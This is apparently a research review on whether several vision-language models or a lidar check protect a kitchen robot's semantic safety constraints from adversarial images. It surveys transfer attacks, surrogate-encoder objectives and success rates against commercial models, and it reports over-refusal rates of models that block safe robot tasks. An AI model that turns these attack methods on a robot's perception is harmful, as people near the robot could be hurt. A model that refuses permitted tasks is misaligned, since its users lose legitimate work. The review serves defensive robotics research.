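# Do several vision-language models, or a lidar check, protect a robot's safety constraints from adversarial images?

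## How a robot gets safety constraints from images, and the argument for asking several sources

Robot safety engineering has dealt mostly with geometry. An engineer defines a set of physical states that the robot must avoid, such as a collision with a wall or too much force on a person's arm, and the control software keeps the robot out of them. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, call this physical safety. Robots that do open-ended work in homes also need what they call semantic safety, such as not serving peanuts to a person with an allergy, not leaving a blanket on a space heater, and not mixing bleach with ammonia when asked to clean a kitchen. A *semantic constraint* is a safety rule that depends on what things are and not only on where they are, so measuring distances is not enough to enforce it.

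Nobody can write down all such rules in advance, so some systems take them from the user at run time. In *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025), a language model converts a person's instructions to a mobile robot, such as "do not go under tables", into structured rules. Other systems use an AI model to get the rules from camera images, with no person involved. A *constraint source* is anything that supplies the robot with the constraints that hold in a scene, whether a model, a sensor check or a fixed rule.

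The running example is a kitchen robot that has to carry a cup of water to the other end of a counter. A hot pan is on the hob, an open laptop on the counter shows a recipe, and a bottle of bleach is by the sink. The robot should not pass the cup over the laptop. On other errands, it should keep plastic off the pan and bleach away from the food. The robot can infer little of this from the objects' shapes, because a hot pan has the same outline as a cold one.

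### From the camera to a list of constraints

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a pipeline from images to safe motion for a robot arm. It starts with about 50 to 200 photographs of the scene, each with a depth value for every pixel and the camera's position. A segmentation model separates the objects in each photograph. The software uses the depth values to turn each object into a cloud of 3D points, then merges the clouds that belong to the same object in different photographs. This produces a 3D map of unlabeled objects.

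The names come from CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one numerical space. It has one network for images and one for text, trained to place a picture and its caption close together. To name an object, the pipeline compares the numbers for its cut-outs with the numbers for each entry in a list of household categories, and picks the entry with the highest cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction). All *CLIP-style models* score how well a text fits an image in this way, and someone has to supply the candidate texts.

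The system then gives the language model, GPT-4o, a short text description of the scene, the name of the object in the robot's hand, and the name of one object in the scene at a time. Brunke and colleagues ask it for three kinds of rule. These cover position, with twelve relations such as "above", "under" and "around"; caution, meaning how fast the hand may approach an object; and tilt. For a cup of water and a laptop, the answers are "not above", "caution" and "do not rotate". The system asks each question about position several times and takes the majority answer.

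The software then turns the words into a region the robot must avoid. For "not above the laptop", it copies the laptop's 3D points to a height beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth solid around the original points and the copies, which forms a column over the laptop.

In this design, GPT-4o receives only a one-word label for the laptop. If CLIP labels it "tray", GPT-4o is asked whether the robot may carry water over a tray, and a correct answer removes the laptop's protection. The bleach has a similar problem even without a labeling error, because the label "bottle" doesn't indicate what is inside.

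### The safety filter and what it guarantees

The last stage is a *safety filter*, a program that changes a robot's commands as little as possible so that the given constraints stay satisfied. The commands may come from a person with a joystick or from a learned policy. In Brunke and colleagues' system, the filter solves a small optimisation problem 45 times a second to find, among the commands that satisfy the constraints, the one closest to the incoming command.

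The constraints enter this problem as control barrier functions. A barrier function *h* assigns a number to every state *x* of the robot: positive where the state is safe, zero on the boundary, negative where the state is forbidden. For the laptop, *h* is positive while the robot's hand is outside the column and negative inside it. The filter admits a command *u* only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \;\ge\; -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

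Here $\dot h(x,u)$ is the rate at which *h* would change if the robot carried out command *u* in state *x*. An engineer chooses the function α, which is zero at *h* = 0 and increases with *h*. It limits how fast the robot may use up its margin. With $\alpha(h)=h^2$, a hand at *h* = 0.4 may lose at most 0.16 of margin per second, a hand at *h* = 0.1 may lose at most 0.01, and a hand on the boundary may lose none. The hand can approach the column, ever more slowly, but cannot enter it. The rule "caution" makes α smaller; in one demonstration with a cup of water, Brunke and colleagues cut it to a quarter.

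If the robot starts in a safe state, the model of its motion is exact, and a command that meets the condition always exists, the robot provably never leaves the safe set. But this guarantee is only about *h*, which comes from the list of constraints. A constraint missing from the list adds no inequality to the optimisation problem, so the robot in the kitchen carries the cup straight over the keyboard while satisfying every condition in the filter.

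This limit is present in the theorems' assumptions. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put a barrier filter behind a learned robot policy and prove that the robot's hand will not hit the obstacle. Their proof assumes "accurate safety assessment", and a vision-language model makes that assessment by choosing the single most critical obstacle. The same limit applies to the results of Brunke and colleagues. Their semantic filter recorded no violations over 40 test trajectories, while a filter with only geometric constraints broke a rule in 42% of time steps when the arm carried water around a laptop and books. They count only violations of the constraints in force, so the total could not include violations of a rule that the language model never produced.

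Deployed filters also fall short of the theorem's other assumptions. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) state that their system estimates the hazard's position and refreshes that estimate only at intervals. If the optimisation problem has no solution, their program logs the event and executes the original command. They therefore present the drop in simulated collisions, from 65.6% to 27.3% of episodes, as a measurement and claim no proof for it.

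### Vision-language models that read the scene directly

Newer systems skip the labels and give the image directly to the model that writes the rules. This model is a *large vision-language model* (LVLM), a language model that also accepts images. A network called the *vision encoder* turns the image into numbers, which the language model processes along with the question. An LVLM can respond to an open question such as "what in this picture should water stay away from?", whereas a CLIP-style model can only score the texts it is given.

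*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system for mobile robots. An LVLM, Gemma 3 27B, receives images from the robot's camera along with general guidelines, and returns rules such as "the area around the wet-floor sign is unsafe". A segmentation model finds the sign in the image, depth data place it on a map, and a barrier filter enforces the resulting constraint. In 60 simulated runs, CORE behaved correctly 95% of the time, compared with 55% for a version that fixed its rules before the start.

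For robot arms, *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses an LVLM to list pairs of objects and the relation each pair should avoid, such as a cup above a laptop. The paper criticises the design of Brunke and colleagues because a language model given only labels can't use any context the labels leave out. In simulations, the image-based system finished the task without entering a hazard region in 81.4% of runs, compared with 34.5% for a baseline that used a text description of the scene. This is decent evidence for using the image on ordinary scenes, but doing so also exposes the model that writes the safety constraints to any tampering with the image.

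LVLMs are slow, and CORE's model needs about four seconds per answer. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Your Model Already Knows* that most filters of this type therefore query the model only once, at the start of an episode, and that the constraints become outdated when objects move. Agarwal and Raghunathan's system tracks the hazard as it moves, but the first detection fixes which object counts as the hazard, so an attack that causes a wrong answer at the start affects the whole episode.

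*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) uses geometry to avoid collisions and the LVLM only to set α, the level of caution, under a cap that depends on distance and speed. The robot left about 40 centimetres more room for a person than for a harmless object in the same spot. If the model were deceived, the person could lose that extra room, but the geometric constraint would still apply. This approach does not work for the laptop, because no geometric rule excludes the empty air above it.

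### Missing constraints and invented ones

A constraint source can omit a rule that the scene calls for, which is dangerous because the robot may then carry water over the laptop. It can also invent an unnecessary rule, so that the robot stops, takes a longer route, or refuses the task. In most kitchens this is a nuisance, but if a robot refuses often enough, people will switch it off or disable its filter.

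Brunke and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a set of more than 50 known constraints. When it had to list all the rules at once, it found 78% of the true ones, but only 29% of the rules it listed were right. With a separate question for each object and relation, it found 99%, and 60% of its rules were right. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the team adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on their validation data.

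Sosa Guzmán and colleagues compared seven models on ordinary images, once with a plain prompt and once with a toolset, which is a fixed list of safety functions that the model has to call. They counted missed hazards and refusals of tasks that the robot could have done safely. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Hazards missed, plain prompt | Safe tasks refused, plain prompt | Hazards missed, toolset | Safe tasks refused, toolset |
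|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0 | 79.8 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 25.6 | 60.3 | 9.3 |
| Gemini ER 2 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 41.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0 | 0.0 | 23.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7 | 10.9 | 23.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 1.6 |

The toolset stopped GPT-4o from refusing nearly everything. It also made Gemini 3.1 Pro refuse less often, but miss many more hazards. Even without an attack, the best models miss a few hazards in a hundred, which is already a reason to consult a second model. How much the second model helps depends on whether the two miss the same hazards, which can't be determined from a table with one rate per model.

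CORE produced both failures too. In simulation, its model sometimes named a hazard only after the robot had reached it. On a real four-legged robot, it once wrote a rule so strict that the robot could not take a safe path. Ravichandran and colleagues use such errors to calibrate a bound under which 90% of trajectories stay safe. The bound depends on the average error rate over ordinary images, but an attacker's images could cause more errors.

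### Adversarial images

An *adversarial image* is one that someone has deliberately altered, often barely visibly, so that a model misreads it. In the standard laboratory version, the attacker may change every pixel value by at most ε, the *perturbation budget*. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 16/255 allows a change of about 6% of the full range, or 16 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. A larger budget makes the attack easier and the alteration easier to notice, so success rates measured at different budgets are not comparable.

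Editing pixels requires access to the image somewhere between the camera and the model. Sinha and colleagues describe one way an attacker could get it. Many robot models are too large to run on the robot, so the robot sends its images to a remote server, and an intruder on that connection could erase a caution sign from them. An attacker without such access has to change the scene itself, for instance with misleading printed words or an adversarial patch, a conspicuous pattern confined to one area. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) develops patches against models that turn images directly into robot motion, and describes the robustness of such models as largely unexplored. For a patch, size and position matter, and ε in its usual sense does not apply.

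The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's result, under a stated test of success. The same attack can have very different ASRs under different tests. If an attack makes CLIP label the laptop "monitor" every time, its ASR is 100% when success means a wrong label. But GPT-4o would presumably still object to water over a monitor, so the ASR could be close to zero when success means that the constraint disappears, which is the test that matters in the kitchen.

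### The argument for redundancy

If one source can fail, or an attacker can make it fail, the natural response is to consult several. Repeating the question to one model, as Brunke and colleagues do, is weaker because it only averages out random variation in the answers. If CLIP has already mislabeled the laptop as a tray, every repetition of the question contains the same wrong label. *Redundancy* here means using several different sources, such as two or three models from different developers, or a model and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Feng and colleagues' robot already has both a lidar and a vision model, but it uses the lidar map for ordinary collision avoidance and the vision model to find the objects that the user's rules mention.

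Engineers have long relied on independent backups, but according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, a separate safety checker is effective only if it has valid constraints, works fast enough and has "sufficiently independent failure modes". The argument that redundancy strongly protects a robot under attack needs four premises.

1. *The combining rule lets one undeceived source keep the constraint.* The combining rule is whatever turns several answers into one set of constraints. If the filter enforces every constraint that any source reports, a single correct report about the laptop is enough. Under a majority vote among three models, it is not.
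2. *An input that deceives one source usually fails on the next.* The picture that turns the laptop into a tray for one model should leave it a laptop for another. Researchers call the opposite outcome transfer: an adversarial image works on a model for which nobody prepared it.
3. *Deceiving all the sources costs much more than deceiving one.* The cost includes the models an attacker must hold, computation, test queries, physical access to the kitchen, and the risk that somebody notices.
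4. *A physical sensor can perceive what the constraint is about.* A lidar is indifferent to altered pixels, but it adds protection only if something in its measurements bears on whether the slab on the counter is a laptop, whether the pan is hot, or whether the bottle holds bleach.

The case for adding more models depends on the combining rule, how rarely attacks transfer between models, and the extra cost. The case for adding a sensor also depends on the claim about perception. Any of these premises could be false even if the others are true, and the following sections check each one against published measurements.

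## Why an image made to fool one model can fool another

A second model protects the laptop only if images that fool the first model usually fail on the second. Sometimes they do fail, but sometimes they work nearly as well as on the model they were made for. Researchers have offered four explanations, and which one is right affects the choice of a backup model for a robot. A model with different parts is a good backup if models fail together because they share parts, but changing supplier will not help much if the cause is that every model learns the same patterns from pictures of the world.

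### What counts as transfer

*Transfer* is the success of an adversarial image on a model that played no part in its preparation. The attacker prepares the image on a *surrogate model*, which they hold and can inspect, and then shows it to a *victim model*, which they cannot. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, define this for a single image. Let *x* be the original photograph, δ the change to its pixels, *q* the question and *y* the correct answer. If the attacker computed δ from the surrogate *S* alone, then for a victim *V*

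$$\mathcal T(S\to V;\,x,q,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } V(x+\delta,\,q)\neq y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The average of this number over many images is the ASR on that victim. The attack is *untargeted*, meaning that any wrong answer counts. A *targeted* attack succeeds only if the victim gives the answer the attacker chose. Nearly all the measurements below are untargeted. A wrong label such as "monitor" can leave the laptop's constraint in place, so the chance of losing that constraint is probably lower than the ASR.

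Transfer attacks are easy to confuse with white-box and query attacks. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model and can compute how each pixel affects its answer. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target many trial images and adjusts them based on its outputs. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) separates query attacks that use the model's numerical scores from those that use only its final answer. A transfer attack needs no contact with the target before the real attempt, so the target's owner has no trial queries to detect.

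An attack can succeed far less often on other models than on the one the attacker had full access to. Zhang and colleagues used an older attack to prepare images on the open model BLIP-2, which misdescribed 84.4% of them. The same images fooled LLaVA, another open model, 28.4% of the time and Kimi-VL 23.2% of the time.

Some adversarial images also work across many questions put to the same model. A typical LVLM computes its answer as

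$$V(x,q)=L\big(M(f(x)),\,q\big)$$

where *f* is the vision encoder, *M* is a small network that converts the encoder's numbers into the language model's format, and *L* is the language model. The encoder processes the image without reference to the question. If the attacker has corrupted *f(x)*, rewording the question does not restore what the encoder lost. This is a weakness of one model, and it does not show that a model with another encoder would fail too.

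### Preparing an image without the victim

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, carried out an early study of transfer to LVLMs. They wanted open models such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 to describe a photograph as something of the attacker's choosing, and they used publicly available encoders such as CLIP as surrogates. In one version, they generated a picture of the desired scene and altered the original photograph until the surrogate's numbers for the two images nearly matched. With several surrogates, the general objective is

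$$\max_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\cos\!\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x_{\text{tar}})\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the photograph of the counter, δ is the change the attacker searches for, $x_{\text{tar}}$ is the target image, such as a picture of a tray, and $f_i$ is the *i*-th of *T* surrogate encoders. The cosine measures how similar an encoder's numbers for the altered photograph are to its numbers for the tray, and dividing the sum by *T* averages this similarity over all the surrogates. The constraint keeps the change to every pixel within the perturbation budget ε. Zhao and colleagues used one encoder at a time, so *T* was 1. In an untargeted attack, the attacker instead pushes the altered image's numbers away from those of the original photograph.

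The victim appears nowhere in this formula. For a small change, the victim's error grows by about

$$\delta\cdot\nabla_x \mathcal L_V(x)$$

where $\mathcal L_V$ measures the victim's error and $\nabla_x \mathcal L_V(x)$, its gradient, lists how fast that error rises as each pixel value increases. The attacker can only follow the surrogates' gradients. If the victim's gradient points in a similar direction, the image transfers. If the two are at right angles, the change is harmless noise to the victim.

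This also explains why averaging gradients over several surrogates can help. Suppose each surrogate's gradient is a common part *c* plus a part $s_i$ specific to that model. Averaging over *T* surrogates leaves *c*, the part that may also work on the victim, unchanged. If the $s_i$ are unrelated and similar in size, their mean shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. If the surrogates all have the same $s_i$, averaging doesn't shrink it.

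Success on the surrogate can therefore be a poor guide to success on other models. When Zhao and colleagues altered photographs to match a target text directly, the match scored 0.570 on average under one CLIP encoder, while genuine pictures of the target scored 0.313. A score so far above that of genuine pictures suggests that the change exploits something specific to that encoder. Zhao and colleagues state that transfer depends heavily on how similar the victim and surrogate are.

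### Shared vision encoders

The simplest explanation is that the attacked models contain the model used to make the image. Developers often build an LVLM by attaching a language model to a ready-made vision encoder. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use CLIP-L/14, which anyone can download, so an attacker has full access to the vision encoder of both models.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by keeping LLaVA as the victim and changing the surrogate. They altered photographs from a captioning dataset with ε = 8/255, asked LLaVA to describe each one in a sentence, and had another model judge whether the sentence plausibly described the original photograph. They also used several CLIP models to measure the similarity between caption and original, which was 0.3151 for unaltered photographs.

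| Surrogate | Relation to LLaVA's own encoder | ASR (%) | Similarity of caption to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L/14 | identical | 55.4 | 0.2971 |
| CLIP-B/16 | smaller encoder from the same developer | 36.6 | 0.3104 |
| SigLIP | other developer, also trained on captioned images | 34.2 | 0.3116 |
| DINOv2-B | trained on images without captions | 19.6 | 0.3161 |

The ASR is about a third lower for images prepared on CLIP-B/16 or SigLIP than for those prepared on the matching encoder, and almost two-thirds lower for images prepared on DINOv2. But the last column shows that captions of the DINOv2 images matched the originals as well as captions of untouched photographs did, so that attack probably had almost no effect. One older attack, prepared on SigLIP, also left the similarity practically unchanged (0.3147) and still had an ASR of 19.8%. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often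 the judge rejects LLaVA's captions of unaltered photographs, but these figures suggest a rate between 16% and 20%. If about 19 percentage points of every ASR are false alarms, the real effect is about 36 points for the matching encoder, 18 for CLIP-B/16, 15 for SigLIP and close to zero for DINOv2.

The experiment has other limits. Zhang and colleagues report a sample of 1,000 photographs, but every attack success rate in this comparison is a multiple of 0.2%, as it would be with 500. With either sample size, the margin of error is three or four percentage points, so the difference between CLIP-B/16 and SigLIP could be chance. When four judge models rated the same 100 captions, pairs of judges agreed about 90% of the time. Part of the attack relies on a text encoder, which DINOv2 lacks, so the attack's low success rate on DINOv2 may partly reflect that mismatch.

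Transfer does not require a shared encoder. Images made using CLIP-L/14 also fooled four open models with other encoders, at rates from 33.2% for Kimi-VL to 41.2% for InternVL3. Models with the same encoder can also differ in how often they are fooled. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA share an encoder, but the attack success rate was 99.8% for OpenFlamingo and 55.4% for LLaVA. OpenFlamingo is a weaker model in general. In a separate test with small, unaltered pictures, it misclassified 54.0%, compared with 7.2% for LLaVA. Zhang and colleagues therefore give two conditions for transfer. The altered image has to corrupt the output of the victim's encoder, and the corruption has to get through the language model and change the answer. A better language model seems to recover some of what the encoder lost, but far from all of it.

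### Overlapping training data

Models might also fail alike because most large vision models train on overlapping collections of images and captions from the web. The evidence for this explanation is weak. OpenAI trained CLIP-B/16 and CLIP-L/14 on the same data, while Google trained SigLIP on its own collection. If training on the same data were the main cause, CLIP-B/16 should have been a much better surrogate for LLaVA than SigLIP, but it was not.

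*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of four models. ALBEF and TCL are closely related and combine image and text in joint layers. The other two are versions of CLIP with the same training but different image networks. One uses a transformer (ViT), which divides the image into patches and relates all of them to each other, and the other uses a convolutional network (CNN), which builds up from local patterns. Each model had to pick the right caption for a photograph, and the attack succeeded if a caption that had ranked first no longer did. Each cell of the table gives two ASRs in percent, the first for a basic attack on the image alone and the second for the paper's own attack, which also replaces one word of the caption. The budget was 8/255.

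| Surrogate | Victim ALBEF | Victim TCL | Victim CLIP-ViT | Victim CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 92 / 100 | 24 / 98 | 11 / 70 | 14 / 71 |
| TCL | 35 / 93 | 89 / 100 | 10 / 68 | 15 / 69 |
| CLIP-ViT | 3 / 62 | 5 / 65 | 70 / 100 | 13 / 83 |
| CLIP-CNN | 2 / 50 | 5 / 59 | 6 / 71 | 90 / 100 |

Images made to fool CLIP-CNN are no better at fooling CLIP-ViT than images made to fool ALBEF, even though CLIP-CNN learned from the same data as CLIP-ViT and ALBEF did not. Shared training data does seem to help when CLIP-CNN is the target, since the stronger attack reaches 83% with images made on CLIP-ViT and only 71% with images made on ALBEF. Shared data may therefore help somewhat, but the figures for ALBEF and TCL show that a shared design helps more.

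The second figures overstate the danger to a robot, because an attacker who tampers with the camera image cannot also edit the robot's question. An older attack that changes only the caption fooled CLIP-ViT in about 29% of cases, whichever surrogate the attacker used, so changes to the text account for part of the total. The first figures are closer to the robot's situation, but they come from a basic method, and attacks made with better methods fool other models more often.

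Neither study trained the same network on two different collections, which would be the clean test of this explanation.

### Features that are useful and fragile

Transfer can also happen between models that share no parts or training images. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain faint patterns that people ignore but that predict the correct label well. A model trained for accuracy learns to rely on them. A small change to the pixels can alter these patterns and fool any model that uses them.

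"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which researchers slightly altered images so that a model mistook, say, a dog for a cat, then labeled those images "cat". To a person, the images looked mislabeled. But a new model trained only on them still recognized ordinary cats and dogs far better than chance. The alterations therefore contained real information about cats that another model could learn.

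Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give a proof that supports this way of thinking. They consider a network that first turns an image into *H* internal numbers φ(x) and then combines these with weights *w*, so that its output is $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second network uses different internal numbers, $\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, and different weights, $\tilde w=Q^{\top}w$, where *Q* is any invertible matrix. For an altered image, the second network's output is

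$$\tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x+\delta)=w\cdot QQ^{-1}\phi(x+\delta)=w\cdot\phi(x+\delta)$$

which is exactly the first network's output. Every pixel attack transfers perfectly, although the internal numbers of the two networks may look nothing alike. An attack on the internal numbers themselves behaves differently. If *Q* is a random rotation, the harm such an attack does to the second network, as a fraction of the harm to the first, averages zero and has a typical size of $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, about 2.5% when *H* is 1,000.

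Pixel attacks transfer when two models respond to images in the same way, even if they work differently inside. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting numbers. Pixel changes prepared on some of them worked as well, or nearly as well, on the others, while changes to internal numbers mostly failed to transfer. The test used 20 images from one class and allowed pixel changes many times larger than those in the other studies here. All ten networks had the same design and training data, so the test confirms that models with nearly the same behaviour share their failures, but it does not explain why two unrelated models would behave alike.

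Image attacks intended to make LVLMs produce harmful text have mostly not transferred to other models. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the image reaching the language model only as internal numbers. An attacker in the kitchen has an easier job, because they only need to make the model misdescribe the counter.

More direct evidence comes from a test by Yu and colleagues. They prepared pixel changes on real photographs, as is usual, and also on random noise and on the average of all the photographs in a collection. The noise and the average image contain almost nothing to recognise. They then added each change to the real photographs. All the changes fooled the surrogate, CLIP-ViT, but those prepared on noise or on the average image lost much more of their effect on ALBEF and TCL than on CLIP-CNN. Apparently, one component of a pixel change exploits the quirks of a model family, and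 another attacks the visible content and transfers to unrelated models.

The results of Zhang and colleagues also support this. They took the fifth of image patches that mattered most to each of two models and measured the overlap, dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. Two random selections would score 0.11. LLaVA and a CLIP-L/14 encoder on its own scored 0.112, no better than chance, although LLaVA contains that encoder. But when they selected the patches most relevant to a written caption of the image, the overlap with LLaVA's patches rose to 0.223. Concentrating the pixel change on those patches raised the ASR on LLaVA from 48.8% to 55.4%, and on Qwen2.5-VL, which has a different encoder, from 31.2% to 39.0%. This counts against relying on several models for protection, because any model that can recognise a laptop has to use the part of the image that shows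 it.

### Do models become more alike as they grow?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that models' internal representations converge as the models become larger and more capable. It measures this by checking whether two models place the same items close together. Rotating a model's representations changes neither this measure nor the cosine similarity in the attack objective. If two encoders had converged completely, for altered images as well as ordinary ones, a photograph altered so that one encoder places it next to the tray would also be next to the tray in the other. Using several models would then give less protection with each generation.

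Other researchers dispute how strong the convergence is, and agreement on ordinary images does not imply agreement on images that an attacker has altered to be unusual. The little evidence on attacks shows no trend with size. Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, attacked software agents that shop from screenshots. Each scenario showed an expensive item and a cheap one, the instruction was to buy cheaply, and the attack succeeded if the agent picked the expensive item after a change of at most 8/255 to its picture. In a side experiment, they compared encoders:

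| Victim's encoder | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| CLIP-L/14 (reference) | 82 |
| EVA-CLIP, about 8 billion parameters | 52 |
| SigLIP, about 400 million | 45 |
| InternViT, about 6 billion | 39 |

The two very large encoders have the highest and the lowest attack success rates of the three alternatives. EVA-CLIP is a CLIP-style model, and Qian and Kang describe SigLIP and InternViT as the true non-CLIP encoders, so similarity to CLIP fits the ranking better than size does.

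Qian and Kang call this a preliminary probe and warn against treating the figures as definitive estimates. They give no sample size. If they used the 200 scenarios of their main benchmark, the margin of error would be about seven points, and the differences between EVA-CLIP and SigLIP and between SigLIP and InternViT would not be reliable. The reference figure of 82% equals their main result with full access to the victim, so part of the drop to 52% may come from losing that access and not from changing the encoder. The probe does not settle Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, because a fair test would use large models as surrogates too.

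### Which differences protect, and how much

Gupta and colleagues' results with ten classifiers show that differences in random initialisation give practically no protection. The type of network matters a great deal, at least for image classifiers. Wang and colleagues prepared 1,000 images on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, using a standard attack with a perturbation limit of 16/255. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.9% of them, three other convolutional networks misclassified between 37.4% and 57.9%, and a plain vision transformer misclassified only 14.5%. But the protection also depends on the attacker's method. With one of the best attacks in the same comparison, the transformer misclassified 46.3% and the three other convolutional networks each misclassified more than 80%.

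For LVLMs, the vision encoder matters most. When the surrogate and the victim's encoder differ but both learned from captioned images, an attack keeps roughly half its effect: a little under half in Zhang and colleagues' data, after subtracting probable false alarms, and 48% to 63% in Qian and Kang's preliminary figures. An encoder trained without captions may stop nearly all transfer from a CLIP-style surrogate, but the only evidence is the DINOv2 experiment, which used DINOv2 as the surrogate, not the victim. Changing only the language model behind the same encoder gives unpredictable protection, as the gap between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo shows.

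An attacker can recover much of this loss by preparing the image on several models. Qian and Kang tested this in 200 scenarios against GPT-4o, whose encoder is not public. Images prepared on Qwen-VL alone succeeded in 13% of scenarios, those prepared on LLaVA alone in 16%, and those prepared on both in 41%. Trying one image from each surrogate could have succeeded in at most 29%, so the images prepared on both must have worked in some scenarios where neither of the separate images did. Adding a third and then a fourth surrogate raised the rate only to 43% and 45%, which is within the margin of error. The agent had a single turn and the attacker knew the screen layout, so these rates may not carry over to a working shopping agent, let alone a robot.

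In Gupta and colleagues' test, by contrast, going from one surrogate to seven made no difference. Their networks differed only in initialisation, so averaging over them had few model-specific quirks to cancel. Because more varied models share fewer quirks, variety helps both an attacker choosing surrogates and a defender choosing models. A backup model for the kitchen robot is therefore most useful if its encoder is unlike both the first model's and any public encoder that an attacker is likely to use as a surrogate.

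## How often adversarial images transfer between current models

Adversarial images often transfer to commercial models, even though an attacker cannot use their secret vision encoders as surrogates, so secrecy alone does not make a commercial model a good backup for the kitchen robot. Several research groups prepared images on public encoders and sent them to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The best attacks of 2026 succeeded in more than half of the attempts on nearly every commercial model, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Every result below uses this budget unless the text gives another.

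### How researchers measure success

The recent papers all use nearly the same targeted test. Researchers pair a source photograph with an unrelated target photograph and use surrogates to push the source toward the target, as the previous section described. The victim describes the altered source and the target in one short sentence each. Another language model, the judge, rates the similarity of the two sentences from 0 to 1, and the attack counts as a success if the rating reaches a threshold.

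Most of the papers set the threshold at 0.5, but one influential line of work uses 0.3 and so counts some descriptions that are only loosely related to the target. In the judge instructions printed in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a rating between 0.3 and 0.5 means that the two sentences share only a general theme, and a rating between 0.5 and 0.7 means that they have the same subject but differ in perspective or detail.

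This test seems to produce few false alarms, unlike the untargeted captioning test in the previous section. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the two weakest attacks succeeded in at most 1% of attempts on each of the six commercial models, so the judge rarely counted a chance match as a success.

### Results on commercial models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced M-Attack in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. M-Attack compares crops of the source image with crops of the target image, whereas older attacks compared whole images. They reported success rates above 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 at a threshold of 0.3. Wang and colleagues ran M-Attack on GPT-4o with 1,000 image pairs and a threshold of 0.5, and it succeeded in 68.1% of attempts.

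Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) improved M-Attack in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. They found that two consecutive crops of the same image gave nearly unrelated gradients, even when the crops overlapped heavily, so M-Attack's gradient signal was very noisy. Their method, M-Attack-V2, averages over several crops at each step. The paper has several versions that test different victim models, and the figures here come from the one that tests GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. All are success rates in percent at a threshold of 0.3.

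| Victim | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2 with two more surrogates, 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | 53 | 60 | 73 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | 52 | 61 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32 | 61 | 76 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | – | – | 97 | 99 |
| Grok 4.7 | 87 | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72 | 88 | 95 | 99 |

The paper's headline figures come from 100 pairs and are probably too high. With 100 pairs, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. In separate comparisons in the paper, M-Attack-V2 with the same settings succeeded on GPT-6 Luna in 58%, 72% and 76% of attempts. The 2023 attack by Zhao, Pang and colleagues, which matched whole images on a single encoder, succeeded in no more than 4% of attempts on any of the five models in the 1,000-pair test.

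Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested another attack, IAU-FOA, on slightly older models. IAU-FOA matches both small regions and the whole of the two images in each pair, and it varies the altered image's brightness and colour balance while preparing it. They tested six commercial models and then, in August 2026, five newer ones. Each model received the same 1,000 pairs, and the threshold was 0.5. They also ran M-Attack-V2 on the same models.

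| Victim | M-Attack-V2 (%) | IAU-FOA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5 | 55.7 |
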